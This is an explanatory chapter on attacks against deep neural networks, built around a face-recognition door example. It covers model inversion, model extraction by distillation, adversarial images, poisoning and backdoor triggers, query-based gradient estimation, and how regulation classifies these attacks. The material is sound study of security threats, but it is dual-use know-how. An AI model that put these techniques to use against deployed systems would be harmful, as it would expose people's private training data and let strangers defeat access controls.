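# Attacks on Deep Neural Networks: Model Inversion, Model Extraction and Attacks on Visual Systems

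## What a trained network exposes to an attacker

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that training has adjusted to fit examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit this way of working. Writers often sort attacks on trained networks into three classes. Model inversion uses a trained model to reconstruct private information about its training data. Model extraction uses a model's outputs to copy its behaviour or recover its internal numbers. Attacks on visual systems change an image or the physical scene in front of a camera so that a network gives a wrong output or one that the attacker chose.

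### A door that opens for 500 faces

A company with 500 employees might replace its key cards with a camera at the door and train a network on photographs of every employee. When someone stands at the door, the camera sends a picture to the network, which returns 500 confidence scores, one per employee. Confidence scores are the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its possible answers, so each is between 0 and 1 and together they add up to 1. If the highest score is 0.97 and belongs to employee 212, the door opens and the log records that employee. If no score is high enough, the door stays shut. The network runs as an online service, so a person with an account can send it pictures from anywhere. Each picture is called a query, and the network under attack is called the target model.

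Many face-recognition systems have no fixed list of people. They turn each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare it with embeddings on file. Some attacks on these systems still resemble the attack on the simplified 500-person door. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) explains that they adjust an image to raise a similarity score, much as an attacker at the door would raise a confidence score.

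### Parameters, loss and gradients

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each number ranges from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). A colour photograph 64 pixels square therefore contains 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers.

The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of what it receives and puts the results through a simple non-linear function. The weights are the network's parameters. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in their *Nature* review of deep learning, compare them to knobs, and a typical system may have hundreds of millions. The last layer produces one raw score *z* per employee, and a formula named softmax turns the raw scores into confidence scores:

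*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

Before training, the scores are useless. Training uses a loss to measure how wrong they are. The usual loss for a classifier is *L* = −log *p_y*, where *p_y* is the score of the correct employee. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a score of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased by a tiny amount. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, and repeats this over many small batches of photographs until the loss stops falling. The network doesn't store the photographs as files, but each one has changed the parameters slightly, and some trace of it may remain in them.

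Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the output backwards. The same procedure can compute a gradient for the input as well as for the parameters. This input gradient, ∂*L*/∂*x*, has one entry for each of the 12,288 numbers in the picture, and several of the attacks depend on it.

Its early uses were harmless. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see what an image classifier responds to. They held the weights fixed, started from a blank image and changed the image step by step to raise the raw score of one class. The pictures that resulted showed the general look of the class and not any particular training image. They also took existing photographs and asked which pixels mattered. Near a given image *I₀* the score of a class behaves roughly like a linear function,

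*S*(*I*) ≈ *w*ᵀ*I* + *b*,

where *w* is the input gradient at *I₀*. A large entry in *w* marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot, and one backward pass gives all the entries at once.

Each use has a hostile counterpart. In a face classifier, each class is a person, so an image that maximises a class's score may come to resemble that person. In *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch library, Inkawhich (2018) points out that the other attack adjusts the input to raise the loss, using the same backpropagated gradients that training uses to adjust the weights and lower it.

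### Image generators and distillation

An image can score high for employee 212 without looking like a face, because most ways of filling in its 12,288 numbers look like noise. Attackers avoid this by using an image generator, a network *G* that takes a short list of numbers *z*, often a few hundred, and returns a picture *G*(*z*). One common design, the generative adversarial network, trains *G* against a second network that distinguishes generated pictures from real ones. If the training pictures are public photographs of faces, nearly every *z* gives a plausible face, and the attacker can search over *z* instead of over pixels. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) dates this two-stage approach to 2020. A generator used this way is called a generative prior. It captures what faces generally look like, so the attacker needs the target model only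 for the features that distinguish employee 212.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed it to compress a large network, or the average of many networks, into one small enough to deploy with little computation. It works because a model's confidence scores contain much more information than its top answer alone. In their example, a model is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. To make such small probabilities more visible, they flatten the distribution by dividing the raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax.

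Experiments on handwritten digits by Hinton and his co-authors indicate how much information a network's scores contain. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's scores, its errors fell to 74. The researchers then removed every example of the digit 3 from the data they used for distillation. After they corrected a single parameter, the small network classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly, although it had not been trained on any 3s. It had learned about them from the large network's scores on images of other digits, some of which look a little like a 3.

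AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can use the same technique on another company's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three other laboratories of doing this.

### What there is to protect

An attacker can target the photographs used to train the door system's network, the network itself or the correctness of its answers. Computer security usually classifies harms by whether they violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. Reconstructing an employee's face breaches the confidentiality of the data, and copying the network breaches the confidentiality of the model. Getting the network to name the wrong person violates its integrity.

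Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that researchers in this field tend to use "privacy" for the confidentiality of both data and models. The shared term can mislead because the two kinds of leak harm different parties. A leaked face harms the employee, who may never have agreed to the system, while a copied network harms the company that paid for it.

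Availability means that legitimate users can get timely and reliable service. An attacker could disrupt it by, for instance, sending inputs that take the network an unusual amount of energy or time to process, so that other requests have to wait. None of the three classes of attack targets availability. They also exclude poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model during training, because all three target a finished network.

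### The ladder of access

How far an attacker gets depends on what the service returns and what the attacker already knows. The possibilities can be ranked in four levels, although the order is not strict everywhere.

At the lowest level of access, called label-only access, the service returns only the top answer, "employee 212". One answer out of 500 carries at most about nine bits of information (log₂ 500 ≈ 8.97), and the attacker cannot compute a gradient from it. The attacker can, however, alter the picture slightly and see whether the answer changes. Enough trials locate the decision boundary, the border between pictures that get one label and pictures that get another, and the boundary suggests which direction to move in. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that this takes up to tens of thousands of queries, many of them nearly identical, but still regards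 label-only access as the most realistic setting because the attack requires so little access.

With confidence scores the attacker sees all 500 numbers. A change too small to flip the answer may still move the top score from 0.97 to 0.96, and *Robust Privacy* (2026) identifies this sensitivity as what makes inversion through a query interface possible, since each small movement shows whether the last change helped. The attacker can even estimate the input gradient without seeing inside the network, by finite differences:

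∂*L*/∂*xᵢ* ≈ [*L*(*x* + *h eᵢ*) − *L*(*x*)] / *h*

Here *eᵢ* picks out one number in the image and *h* is a small step. The estimate takes one query for the original image and one more for each number in it. An image of 120,000 numbers therefore needs 120,001 queries, the figure given in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). The symmetric version, which steps both up and down, is more accurate but needs 240,000. Even the 64-pixel door photograph would need 12,289 queries for a single gradient, and an attack may take many steps.

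Attackers can avoid estimating the full gradient, which reduces the number of queries they need. The method in *ZOO* (2017) estimates the gradient for only a small batch of pixels before each update to the image, using two queries per pixel. Other attacks change part of the image at random and keep the change if the scores move closer to a misclassification, without estimating a gradient. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), powerful score-based attacks now need only dozens of queries to fool a classifier, while label-only attacks need thousands. The number of queries matters because an operator can charge for them, limit them or notice them. Like much of this literature, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) gives its attacker a fixed query budget for this or a similar reason.

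Hiding the confidence scores looks like a weak defence against inversion, at least for faces. In *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, Liu and Zhu (2026) attacked a face network for 530 people, close in size to the company's door system. A label-only method still recovered the intended person in 52.08% of cases, compared with 57.92% for a method that used confidence scores. A recovery counted only if both the target model and a separate network recognised the result as that person. The gap was much wider on a palmprint network, at 20% against 54%. The two methods also use different algorithms, so neither gap isolates the effect of the scores.

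Label-only and score access are both forms of black-box access, in which the attacker sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access covers a range of cases in which the attacker has additional, but still partial, knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attacker who knows the network's architecture but not its parameters, and one who has data similar to the training data. Either could train a substitute model to imitate the target and compute exact gradients on it. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker prepares altered images entirely on a substitute model, without querying the target. Success then depends on transferability, the tendency of an image that fools one model to fool another.

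The levels of access also don't form a strict order. A former contractor might know the architecture of the door network but have no way to query it, while a stranger with label-only access might build a substitute from the labels. The LOKT attack trains such substitutes on the target's labels and then, as Liu and Zhu describe, inverts the substitutes with full access to their internals.

White-box access is the highest level of access. The attacker has the architecture and every parameter, perhaps from a copy of the file on the computer beside the door. One backward pass gives the exact gradient with respect to every pixel, or with respect to the generator's input *z*. The attacker can also run the network privately as often as the hardware allows, with no query budget and no entries in the company's log. Few outsiders start with this access. Vassilev and colleagues consider the main reason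 to study white-box attacks to be testing a system and its defences against the worst case.

An attacker with full access to a network's internals may still not get a usable gradient. Companies often quantize a network before deployment, storing its numbers with fewer bits, and the rounding this involves has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. When Liu and Zhu ran a white-box inversion attack on palmprint networks with 8-bit numbers, the gradient was zero for one type of network and unavailable for another. An attacker can probably get around this. Liu and Zhu's own method for tuning quantized networks replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, and an attacker who holds the weights could try the same.

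Suppose a company's door is unlocked by a network that recognises employees' faces. In a model inversion attack, the attacker would start from the label "employee 212" and produce a recognisable picture of that employee's face. In a model extraction attack, the attacker would send the network many photographs, record its answers and train a second network to give the same ones. In an attack on the visual system, a stranger would stand in front of the camera, perhaps in specially made glasses, and get the network to identify them as employee 212 and open the door.

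## How attacks are sorted into classes

Attacks such as reconstructing an employee's face, copying the door network and fooling its camera with a pair of glasses differ in several respects at once. Anyone who sorts attacks into classes has to decide which differences count, and researchers have used at least five criteria.

Many classifications sort attacks by the attacker's goal, which may be to learn a secret, force a wrong answer or stop the service from working. Others sort them by the asset at risk. In a face recognition system at a door, this could be the training photographs, the network itself, or the input pictures and output names. Attacks can also be sorted by stage, because an attacker can interfere during training or wait until the network is in use. Another criterion is the attacker's access, which ranges from label-only queries to possession of every parameter. Attacks can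 also be sorted by the kind of data the network processes, such as images, sound, text or computer programs, because a technique that works on one kind may fail on another.

### From intrusion detection to threat models

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, built an early scheme around intrusion detection, in which a program labels network traffic as normal or as an intrusion. The scheme has three axes. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, in which the attacker alters training by controlling some of the training data, from exploratory attacks, in which the attacker leaves training alone and probes the learner or analyses it offline. The second, specificity, runs from targeted attacks, which must succeed on one particular input or a small set, to indiscriminate attacks, which can succeed on any input. The third, security violation, separates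 integrity attacks, which get an intrusion past the detector as normal traffic, from availability attacks, which cause so many missed intrusions and false alarms that the system becomes effectively unusable.

In the door example, an attack is targeted in this sense if it has to admit one particular stranger, and indiscriminate if it may admit any stranger. "Targeted" has since acquired another meaning in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. There, it usually means that the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, such as "employee 212".

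The 2006 scheme did not count inversion or extraction as harms in themselves. Barreno and colleagues knew that an attacker could map the inputs a system accepts by probing it, and that a few well-chosen probes might be enough if the attacker knew the learning algorithm. But they treated what the attacker learned as a means of getting an intrusion through. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), three of whom had worked on the 2006 scheme, added privacy as a third violation in *Adversarial Machine Learning* and acknowledged that the earlier scheme had not captured it. The much later NIST taxonomy has the same title but is a separate work.

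Definitions that suit a detector with two possible outputs are hard to apply to a network with 500. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), define an integrity attack more generally, as one that induces outputs or behaviour of the attacker's choosing. They also consider the whole system around the learning algorithm. The face-recognition system at the door runs from a face through a camera, an image file and the network to a lock, and an attacker may interfere at any of these points.

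A threat model here states where an attacker can interfere, what the attacker knows and can do, and what the attacker wants. During training, the attacker's capabilities range from reading some of the data, through adding or changing examples, to tampering with the learning algorithm. Once the network is in use, attacks differ mainly in how much the attacker knows about it. These criteria constrain each other. For example, an attacker with white-box access already has the parameters and doesn't need to steal them.

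Authors also define white-box attacks differently. Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has some information about the model or its training data. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for attackers with full knowledge and use grey-box for those with partial knowledge. Two papers that report white-box attacks can therefore assume quite different levels of attacker knowledge.

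### Four schemes compared

*Towards Privacy and Security of Deep Learning Systems* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2019) surveys 137 publications and sorts attacks into four classes: model extraction, model inversion, poisoning and adversarial attacks. The classification starts from three assets, which are the training data, the trained model, and the inputs and results of prediction. Two of the classes target the training data, which an attacker can either corrupt (poisoning) or extract information about (model inversion).

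The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. In attacks on predictive AI, which outputs a label or a number as the door network does, the goal is to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. For generative AI, which produces text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse.

In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) sort attacks by their direction between data and models. Poisoning runs from data to model, because the poisoned data corrupts the model. Inversion runs from model to data, and extraction runs from one model to another. The data-to-data class includes attacks such as stripping a watermark from an image.

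The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act lists the attacks and weaknesses that providers of high-risk AI systems must address where appropriate. The list is in the fifth paragraph of the Act's cybersecurity requirement, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 15* page. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Act sets out ethical principles for AI and turns some of them into binding requirements for high-risk systems.

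| Scheme | Basis of the classes | Classes | Place of inversion | Place of extraction | Place of adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Mainly the asset, partly the method | Extraction, inversion, poisoning, adversarial attacks | Its own class | Its own class | Adversarial attacks |
| Vassilev and colleagues, predictive AI | The attacker's goal, then the capability it requires | Availability, integrity, privacy | Privacy, under data reconstruction | Privacy | Integrity, under evasion |
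| Wang and Luan | Direction between data and model | Data to data, data to model, model to data, model to model | Model to data | Model to model | Data to data, in passing |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No single basis | Data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, model flaws | Presumably confidentiality attacks | Presumably confidentiality attacks | Adversarial examples or model evasion |

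The same name can cover different attacks. For example, He and colleagues define inversion as uncovering the composition of the training data or its specific properties. This definition is broad enough to include membership inference and property inference, which Vassilev and colleagues list separately. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data. In property inference, the attacker estimates a fact about the data as a whole, such as the share of records with some sensitive attribute. Counts of inversion attacks are therefore comparable across surveys only if the surveys define inversion the same way.

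Some attacks also fit more than one class in a scheme. The NIST taxonomy shows its three goals as separate circles, but lists poisoning under both availability and integrity, because an attacker can use it to ruin a model or to plant one specific error. Wang and Luan's scheme is less clear about inputs to a finished model. Their text puts jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules, with poisoning in the data-to-model class, but their comparison of the classes uses jailbreak success as a measure for data-to-data attacks. They deliberately give little space to classical adversarial examples, which other surveys cover well. These would be hard to place in the scheme, since the attacker wants a wrong answer from an unchanged model and the classes only link data and models.

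The legal list does not fully match the requirement that introduces it. Paragraph 5 begins by requiring resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance", but someone who reconstructs a face or copies a network alters none of these. Only the later term "confidentiality attacks" seems to cover both acts, and the article neither defines the term nor distinguishes the two. The list also includes "model flaws", which are weaknesses, not attacks. The wording may still influence engineering practice, because the scope of a draft European standard, which iTeh Standards lists as *prEN 18282*, repeats the list almost word for word.

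Article 15 does not bind anyone yet. The high-risk obligations were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones the obligations to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product-safety laws in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The rules may not cover the company's door at all, because the biometric systems in Annex III are those for remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition, and a camera that employees walk up to may not count as remote.

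### Whether extraction is a privacy attack

The NIST taxonomy and He et al. both classify model extraction as an attack on privacy. Researchers in this field tend to say "privacy" where security engineers say "confidentiality", so the label doesn't show that copying a network invades anyone's privacy. In a footnote to the taxonomy, Vassilev et al. describe the violation as a loss of confidential information about a model. If the leak harms individuals, for instance through identity theft, it may also count as a privacy event under NIST's separate privacy framework.

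Papernot and colleagues distinguish confidentiality from privacy by who distrusts whom. A company that distrusts its customers wants to keep its model confidential. Employees who distrust the company, or other users of the system, want to keep their photographs private. However, the paper's overview of attacks lists model extraction under privacy, along with membership inference and training data extraction.

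There is also a substantive reason to call extraction a privacy attack. Models memorise some of their training data, so a thief who recovers the door network's parameters may also obtain traces of employees' faces. Papernot and colleagues give this as a reason extraction has privacy implications. A copy trained only on the network's answers might contain fewer such traces. In the distillation experiment by Hinton and colleagues, the small network learned what 3s look like in general, but there is no evidence that it learned about any particular training image.

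The argument doesn't cover every case. If a company trains a network on its own photographs of road signs and a competitor copies the network, the company loses a trade secret, but nobody's privacy is affected. Extraction is therefore always an attack on confidentiality, and it is also an attack on privacy when the training data is personal and the copy reveals some of it.

The distinction affects the choice of defence. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee obtained by adding random noise during training, limits how much an attacker can learn about any single record in the training data. It can protect an employee's photographs, but it does not cover the network's parameters, so it gives the company no assurance that a competitor cannot copy the network.

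### The objection to three names

The split into inversion, extraction and attacks on visual systems matches none of the four schemes. The main objection to it runs as follows:

1. A classification should divide its field by one rule, so that every attack falls into exactly one class.
2. Model inversion and model extraction take their names from what the attacker obtains, which is information about the data in one case and the model in the other.
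3. Attacks on visual systems take their name from the kind of input that the network processes.
4. What an attacker obtains and what kind of input a network processes are separate matters, and either can vary without the other.
5. The three names therefore do not divide one field by one rule.

The fourth premise is well supported. Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy of attacks on predictive AI is "independent of the modality", meaning the kind of data. They cite evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on text models, and note that researchers run many privacy attacks on image datasets. Evasion is the standard name for using adversarial examples against a deployed model, whatever data it processes. Attackers have also evaded detectors of malicious PDF files and Android apps.

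Taken literally, the three names overlap for some attacks and leave out others. The door network is a visual system, so reconstructing a face from it is both model inversion and an attack on a visual system. A malicious PDF that evades a detector fits none of the three classes.

Most of the double counting disappears if an attack on a visual system is defined more narrowly, as one that makes the network give a wrong or attacker-chosen output. Reconstructing a face then no longer qualifies, even though the attacker sends the network many images in the process. Under this definition, the third class is evasion limited to images. Without that limit, the three classes would be sorted by the property that the attacker violates: the confidentiality of the data, the confidentiality of the model or the integrity of the output. The malicious PDF would then belong to the third class.

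A defender of the original names can instead reject the first premise and treat the names as working labels, which need only mark distinct harms and distinct communities of researchers. The harms in the door example are distinct, since inversion hurts the employee, extraction hurts the company, and a fooled camera endangers everyone who relies on the lock. Research on adversarial attacks is also a large field, accounting for about 46% of the research attention that He and colleagues measured.

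There are also technical reasons for treating images separately. Vassilev and colleagues note that image data is continuous, so an attacker can apply gradient methods to it directly. Papernot and colleagues observe that an attacker disguising malware usually does better to change a few features than to change all of them slightly. In a physical attack on a camera, the alteration also has to survive being photographed and processed, so it often has to be larger.

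The first premise, that a classification needs a single rule and a single place for every attack, would also exclude most of the classifications the field uses. The NIST taxonomy lists poisoning in two places. In the scheme of He and colleagues, "extraction" refers to what the attacker gets and "poisoning" to how the attacker works.

This reply works for organizing a textbook, but a security review has to consider more than the three named classes. An engineer who checked the door system against only those three might not ask where its training photographs came from.

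### Poisoning, backdoors and availability attacks

All four schemes include poisoning, but the three-part split does not. In the door example, an attacker with access to the company's photo archive could add pictures of a stranger labeled as employee 212. After the next round of training, the network would open the door to that stranger without any glasses or altered images.

Even a small amount of corrupted data can matter. Papernot and colleagues cite a theoretical limit due to Kearns and co-authors. If an attacker can modify a fraction *β* of a large training set, a learning algorithm can achieve an error rate of *ε* only if

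*β* ≤ *ε* / (1 + *ε*).

For 90% accuracy, *ε* is 0.1 and the attacker must control no more than about 9.1% of the data. For 99% accuracy, the limit falls to just under 1%. This is a worst-case result, and a real attacker may do much less damage with the same share of the data. For example, attackers have needed to assign random labels to about 40% of the training examples to degrade one older type of classifier, and more careful choices lowered that share by about ten percentage points.

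Huang and colleagues describe a more efficient attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores e-mails by their words. The attacker sends messages containing a large part of the dictionary. When the filter trains on them as spam, it learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. In their tests on a training set of 10,000 messages, the attack was highly effective even when the attacker controlled only a small percentage of the set. This is an availability attack because it aims to make the filter so annoying that the user switches it off.

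A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning. The attacker adds a pattern to some training examples so that the network learns to associate it with a chosen answer, then presents the same pattern later to get that answer. In the door example, the archive might receive photographs of various people wearing a small yellow badge, all labelled as employee 212. The network could then recognise everyone normally but identify a stranger wearing the badge as employee 212. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training and test data.

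To a guard at the door, a backdoor attack would look just like an attack on the visual system, because in both cases someone wears an unusual object and the network gives the wrong name. The difference is that the attacker plants the weakness in a backdoor attack but finds an existing one in an attack on the visual system. Inspecting the network may not show which kind of attack occurred, because Vassilev and colleagues report a result by Khaddaj and co-authors that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data.

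Setting poisoning aside also assumes that training ends before deployment, but some systems keep learning from the inputs they receive. If the door network retrained every week on pictures from its own camera, every visitor would contribute to its training data. Huang and colleagues tested gradual poisoning on a detector of unusual network traffic. The attacker added junk traffic along one route and increased it each week, which taught the detector to treat large volumes there as normal. Within a few weeks, increases of 5% or 15% a week significantly raised the share of later attacks that the detector missed. Increases of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice.

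Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases they list involve systems that keep learning. In 2016, users took less than 24 hours to corrupt Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that updated itself from conversations on Twitter. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of e-mails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted variants of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service for identifying malicious files, and caused it to misclassify that family.

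Attackers can reduce availability without interfering with training, either by submitting inputs that are slow to process or by using an altered image to take a system out of service. Papernot and colleagues point out that availability means little for a model in isolation but is meaningful for the system that depends on it. In their example, a self-driving car stops immediately when it receives altered visual input, so its owner can't use it. Similarly, someone could put a patterned sticker near the door camera that pushed every employee's score below the threshold. All 500 employees would be locked out, even though the network still answered every query on time.

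## Model inversion

The door network takes a picture and returns a name. In a model inversion attack, an attacker starts with a name and uses the network to reconstruct private information about its training pictures.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, define the attack as a procedure *A* that combines a trained model *f* with prior knowledge *K* to produce an estimate

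*X̂* = *A*(*f*, *K*)

of the training data *X*, or of sensitive characteristics that the model represents. The attacker wants *X̂* to be as close to *X* as possible but cannot measure the distance without having *X*, so only researchers who hold the private data can score an attack. The prior knowledge may in principle be empty, but it rarely is. At the door, it might consist of the label "employee 212" and a collection of public photographs of other people.

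Surveys differ on how much an attacker can recover. Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, write that inversion can fully reconstruct training samples, while Zhou and colleagues expect it to recover representative examples, attributes or a subset of the data. Experiments on faces support the more modest description from Zhou and colleagues.

### Inversion and its neighbours

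Several related attacks also draw private information out of a model or its training, but the attacker learns something different in each.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Example at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | What the private data behind a label look like | A picture of employee 212's face, starting from the label |
| Membership inference | Whether a known record was in the training data | Whether the company trained on a particular photograph of a former employee |
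| Attribute inference | A missing detail about a partly known person | Whether employee 212 has a moustache, given a photograph of them in a face mask |
| Property inference | A fact about the training data as a whole | The share of the 500 employees who wear glasses |
| Training-data extraction | A record that a generative model has memorised | An actual staff photograph, if the company had also trained an image generator on its archive |
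| Reconstruction from shared gradients | The examples that produced a training update | A photograph from one branch office, recovered from the update it sent while two branches trained the network jointly |

Membership inference relies on a model behaving differently on inputs it was trained on. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), the attacker trains a second model to recognise that difference in the target model's predictions.

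To reconstruct training data from gradients, an attacker must observe the training process. In joint training, participants keep their data and send each other only gradients. An eavesdropper searches for an input *x′* and a label *y′* whose gradient ∇*W′* matches the observed gradient ∇*W*, by minimising the distance ‖∇*W′* − ∇*W*‖. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses*, count this as model inversion, whereas Zhou and colleagues treat it separately because the attacker observes a training gradient rather than a finished model.

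The border with attribute inference is also blurred, since the study that introduced the term "model inversion" inferred a missing attribute.

### Genetic markers from a drug dose

Warfarin is a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose varies widely between patients, partly because of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) fitted a linear regression that predicts a patient's stable dose from both genes and from details such as age, height, weight and race. They fitted the model on 2,644 patients and validated it on another 853.

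Their attacker has the model and knows a patient's actual dose *y*, some background details and how common each value of each attribute is. The attacker wants the patient's genotype. VKORC1 has only three possible combinations in this dataset, so the attacker can try them all. For each one, the attacker completes the patient's record, runs it through the model and checks how well the predicted dose fits the real one. The attacker then chooses the genotype that maximises

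Σₓ *π*(*y*, *f*(*x*)) · Πᵢ *pᵢ*(*xᵢ*).

The sum covers every complete record *x* that has this genotype and agrees with the known details. The term *π*(*y*, *f*(*x*)) is the probability that the true dose is *y* when the model predicts *f*(*x*), and *pᵢ*(*xᵢ*) is the frequency of each attribute value.

Always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype is correct for 36% of patients. The attack improved on this by up to 22 percentage points and came within about 5 points of a model trained directly to predict the genotype. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the directly trained model beat the 75% accuracy of guessing. An attacker can recover an attribute only if the model links it clearly enough to its output.

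Most of the attack's gain in predicting VKORC1 variants didn't depend on whether a patient was in the training data. The attack was only about 3 points more accurate for training patients than for validation patients, and this difference is the part that leaks from the training records. The attack mainly exploited a general relation between gene and dose, which applies equally to people who contributed no data.

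### Faces from confidence scores

Trying every possible image of a face is infeasible when each image has about 10,304 pixels and each pixel can take many values. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015), which used images of this size, therefore replaced the exhaustive search with gradient descent.

They trained three networks on black-and-white photographs of 40 people, using seven pictures of each. To recover person *y*, the attack starts from an image whose pixels are all zero and repeatedly lowers the cost

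*c*(*x*) = 1 − *p_y*(*x*),

where *p_y*(*x*) is the network's confidence that image *x* shows person *y*. Each step moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises this confidence, and the attack stops after at most 5,000 steps.

The researchers then hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to match each reconstruction to one of five real faces, or to say that the person was not among them. For the simplest network, which had no hidden layers, the workers' majority answer was right 75% of the time overall, and they picked out the target in up to 87% of the line-ups that included the person. The two networks with hidden layers produced fainter or blurrier reconstructions, but the workers still did at least twice as well as chance. The attack took 1.4 seconds on the simplest network and about 21 minutes on the slowest.

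### Attack accuracy and feature distance

Human line-ups are slow to run at scale. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, used automatic measures that later work has largely kept. The main one is attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier *E* assigns to the intended person:

attack accuracy = (number of reconstructions *x̂* with *E*(*x̂*) = *y*) / (number of reconstructions).

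The evaluation classifier recognizes the same people as the target model but has to be a different network, because a reconstruction may exploit quirks of the target and score highly on it without resembling anyone. Zhang and colleagues used an evaluation classifier for faces that was 96% accurate on the people in question.

Feature distance measures how close a reconstruction is to the person's real photographs. The evaluator's second-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers, *φ*(*x*), that describes its features. The distance is

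‖*φ*(*x̂*) − *μ_y*‖₂,

where *μ_y* is the average of *φ* over the real images of person *y*. Some studies measure the distance to the nearest training photograph instead of the average. Lower is better, but the scale depends on the network that supplies the features, so distances are comparable only when that network is the same. Pixel-by-pixel similarity would be a poor substitute, because a shifted or rotated face still identifies its owner.

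### Why searching over pixels fails on deep networks

Zhang and colleagues tried the 2015 method on three deep networks, each trained to recognise 1,000 celebrities. Its attack accuracy was about 0% on all three. The target networks still assigned the resulting images to the intended people, because the search had found adversarial examples, patterns that a person would not recognise as anything.

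Realistic faces occupy only a thin, curved region, called a manifold, in the space of all possible values for an image's 12,288 numbers. Nothing in the cost function keeps the search near this region.

The gradient also does little to guide a pixel search. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng and co-authors measured how much of the pixel gradient points along the manifold of a face generator. Their score is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection onto the manifold, so 1 means full alignment. A random direction scores about √(*k*/*d*) on average, where *k* is the number of dimensions of the manifold and *d* is the number of values in the image. With *k* = 128 and *d* = 12,288, this is about 0.10. Gradients from ordinarily trained networks scored only slightly higher than random directions, so most of each step in a pixel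 search changes the image in ways that have little to do with faces.

### The generative attack

Searching with a generative prior avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues called their version the generative model-inversion attack, or GMI. Against the door network, it would go as follows:

1. The attacker collects public photographs of faces, none of which has to show an employee. On these the attacker trains a generator *G* and a discriminator *D*, a network that scores how realistic a picture looks.
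2. The attacker draws a random latent code *z*, the short list of numbers that *G* turns into a face, and passes the picture *G*(*z*) through the door network.
3. Gradient descent adjusts *z* so that the picture gets a higher score for employee 212 and stays realistic.
4. The attacker repeats the search from other random codes and keeps the best result.

The search in the third step solves

*ẑ* = arg min_*z* [ *λ* *L*_id(*z*) + *L*_prior(*z*) ],

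*L*_id(*z*) = −log *p_y*(*G*(*z*)),  *L*_prior(*z*) = −*D*(*G*(*z*)).

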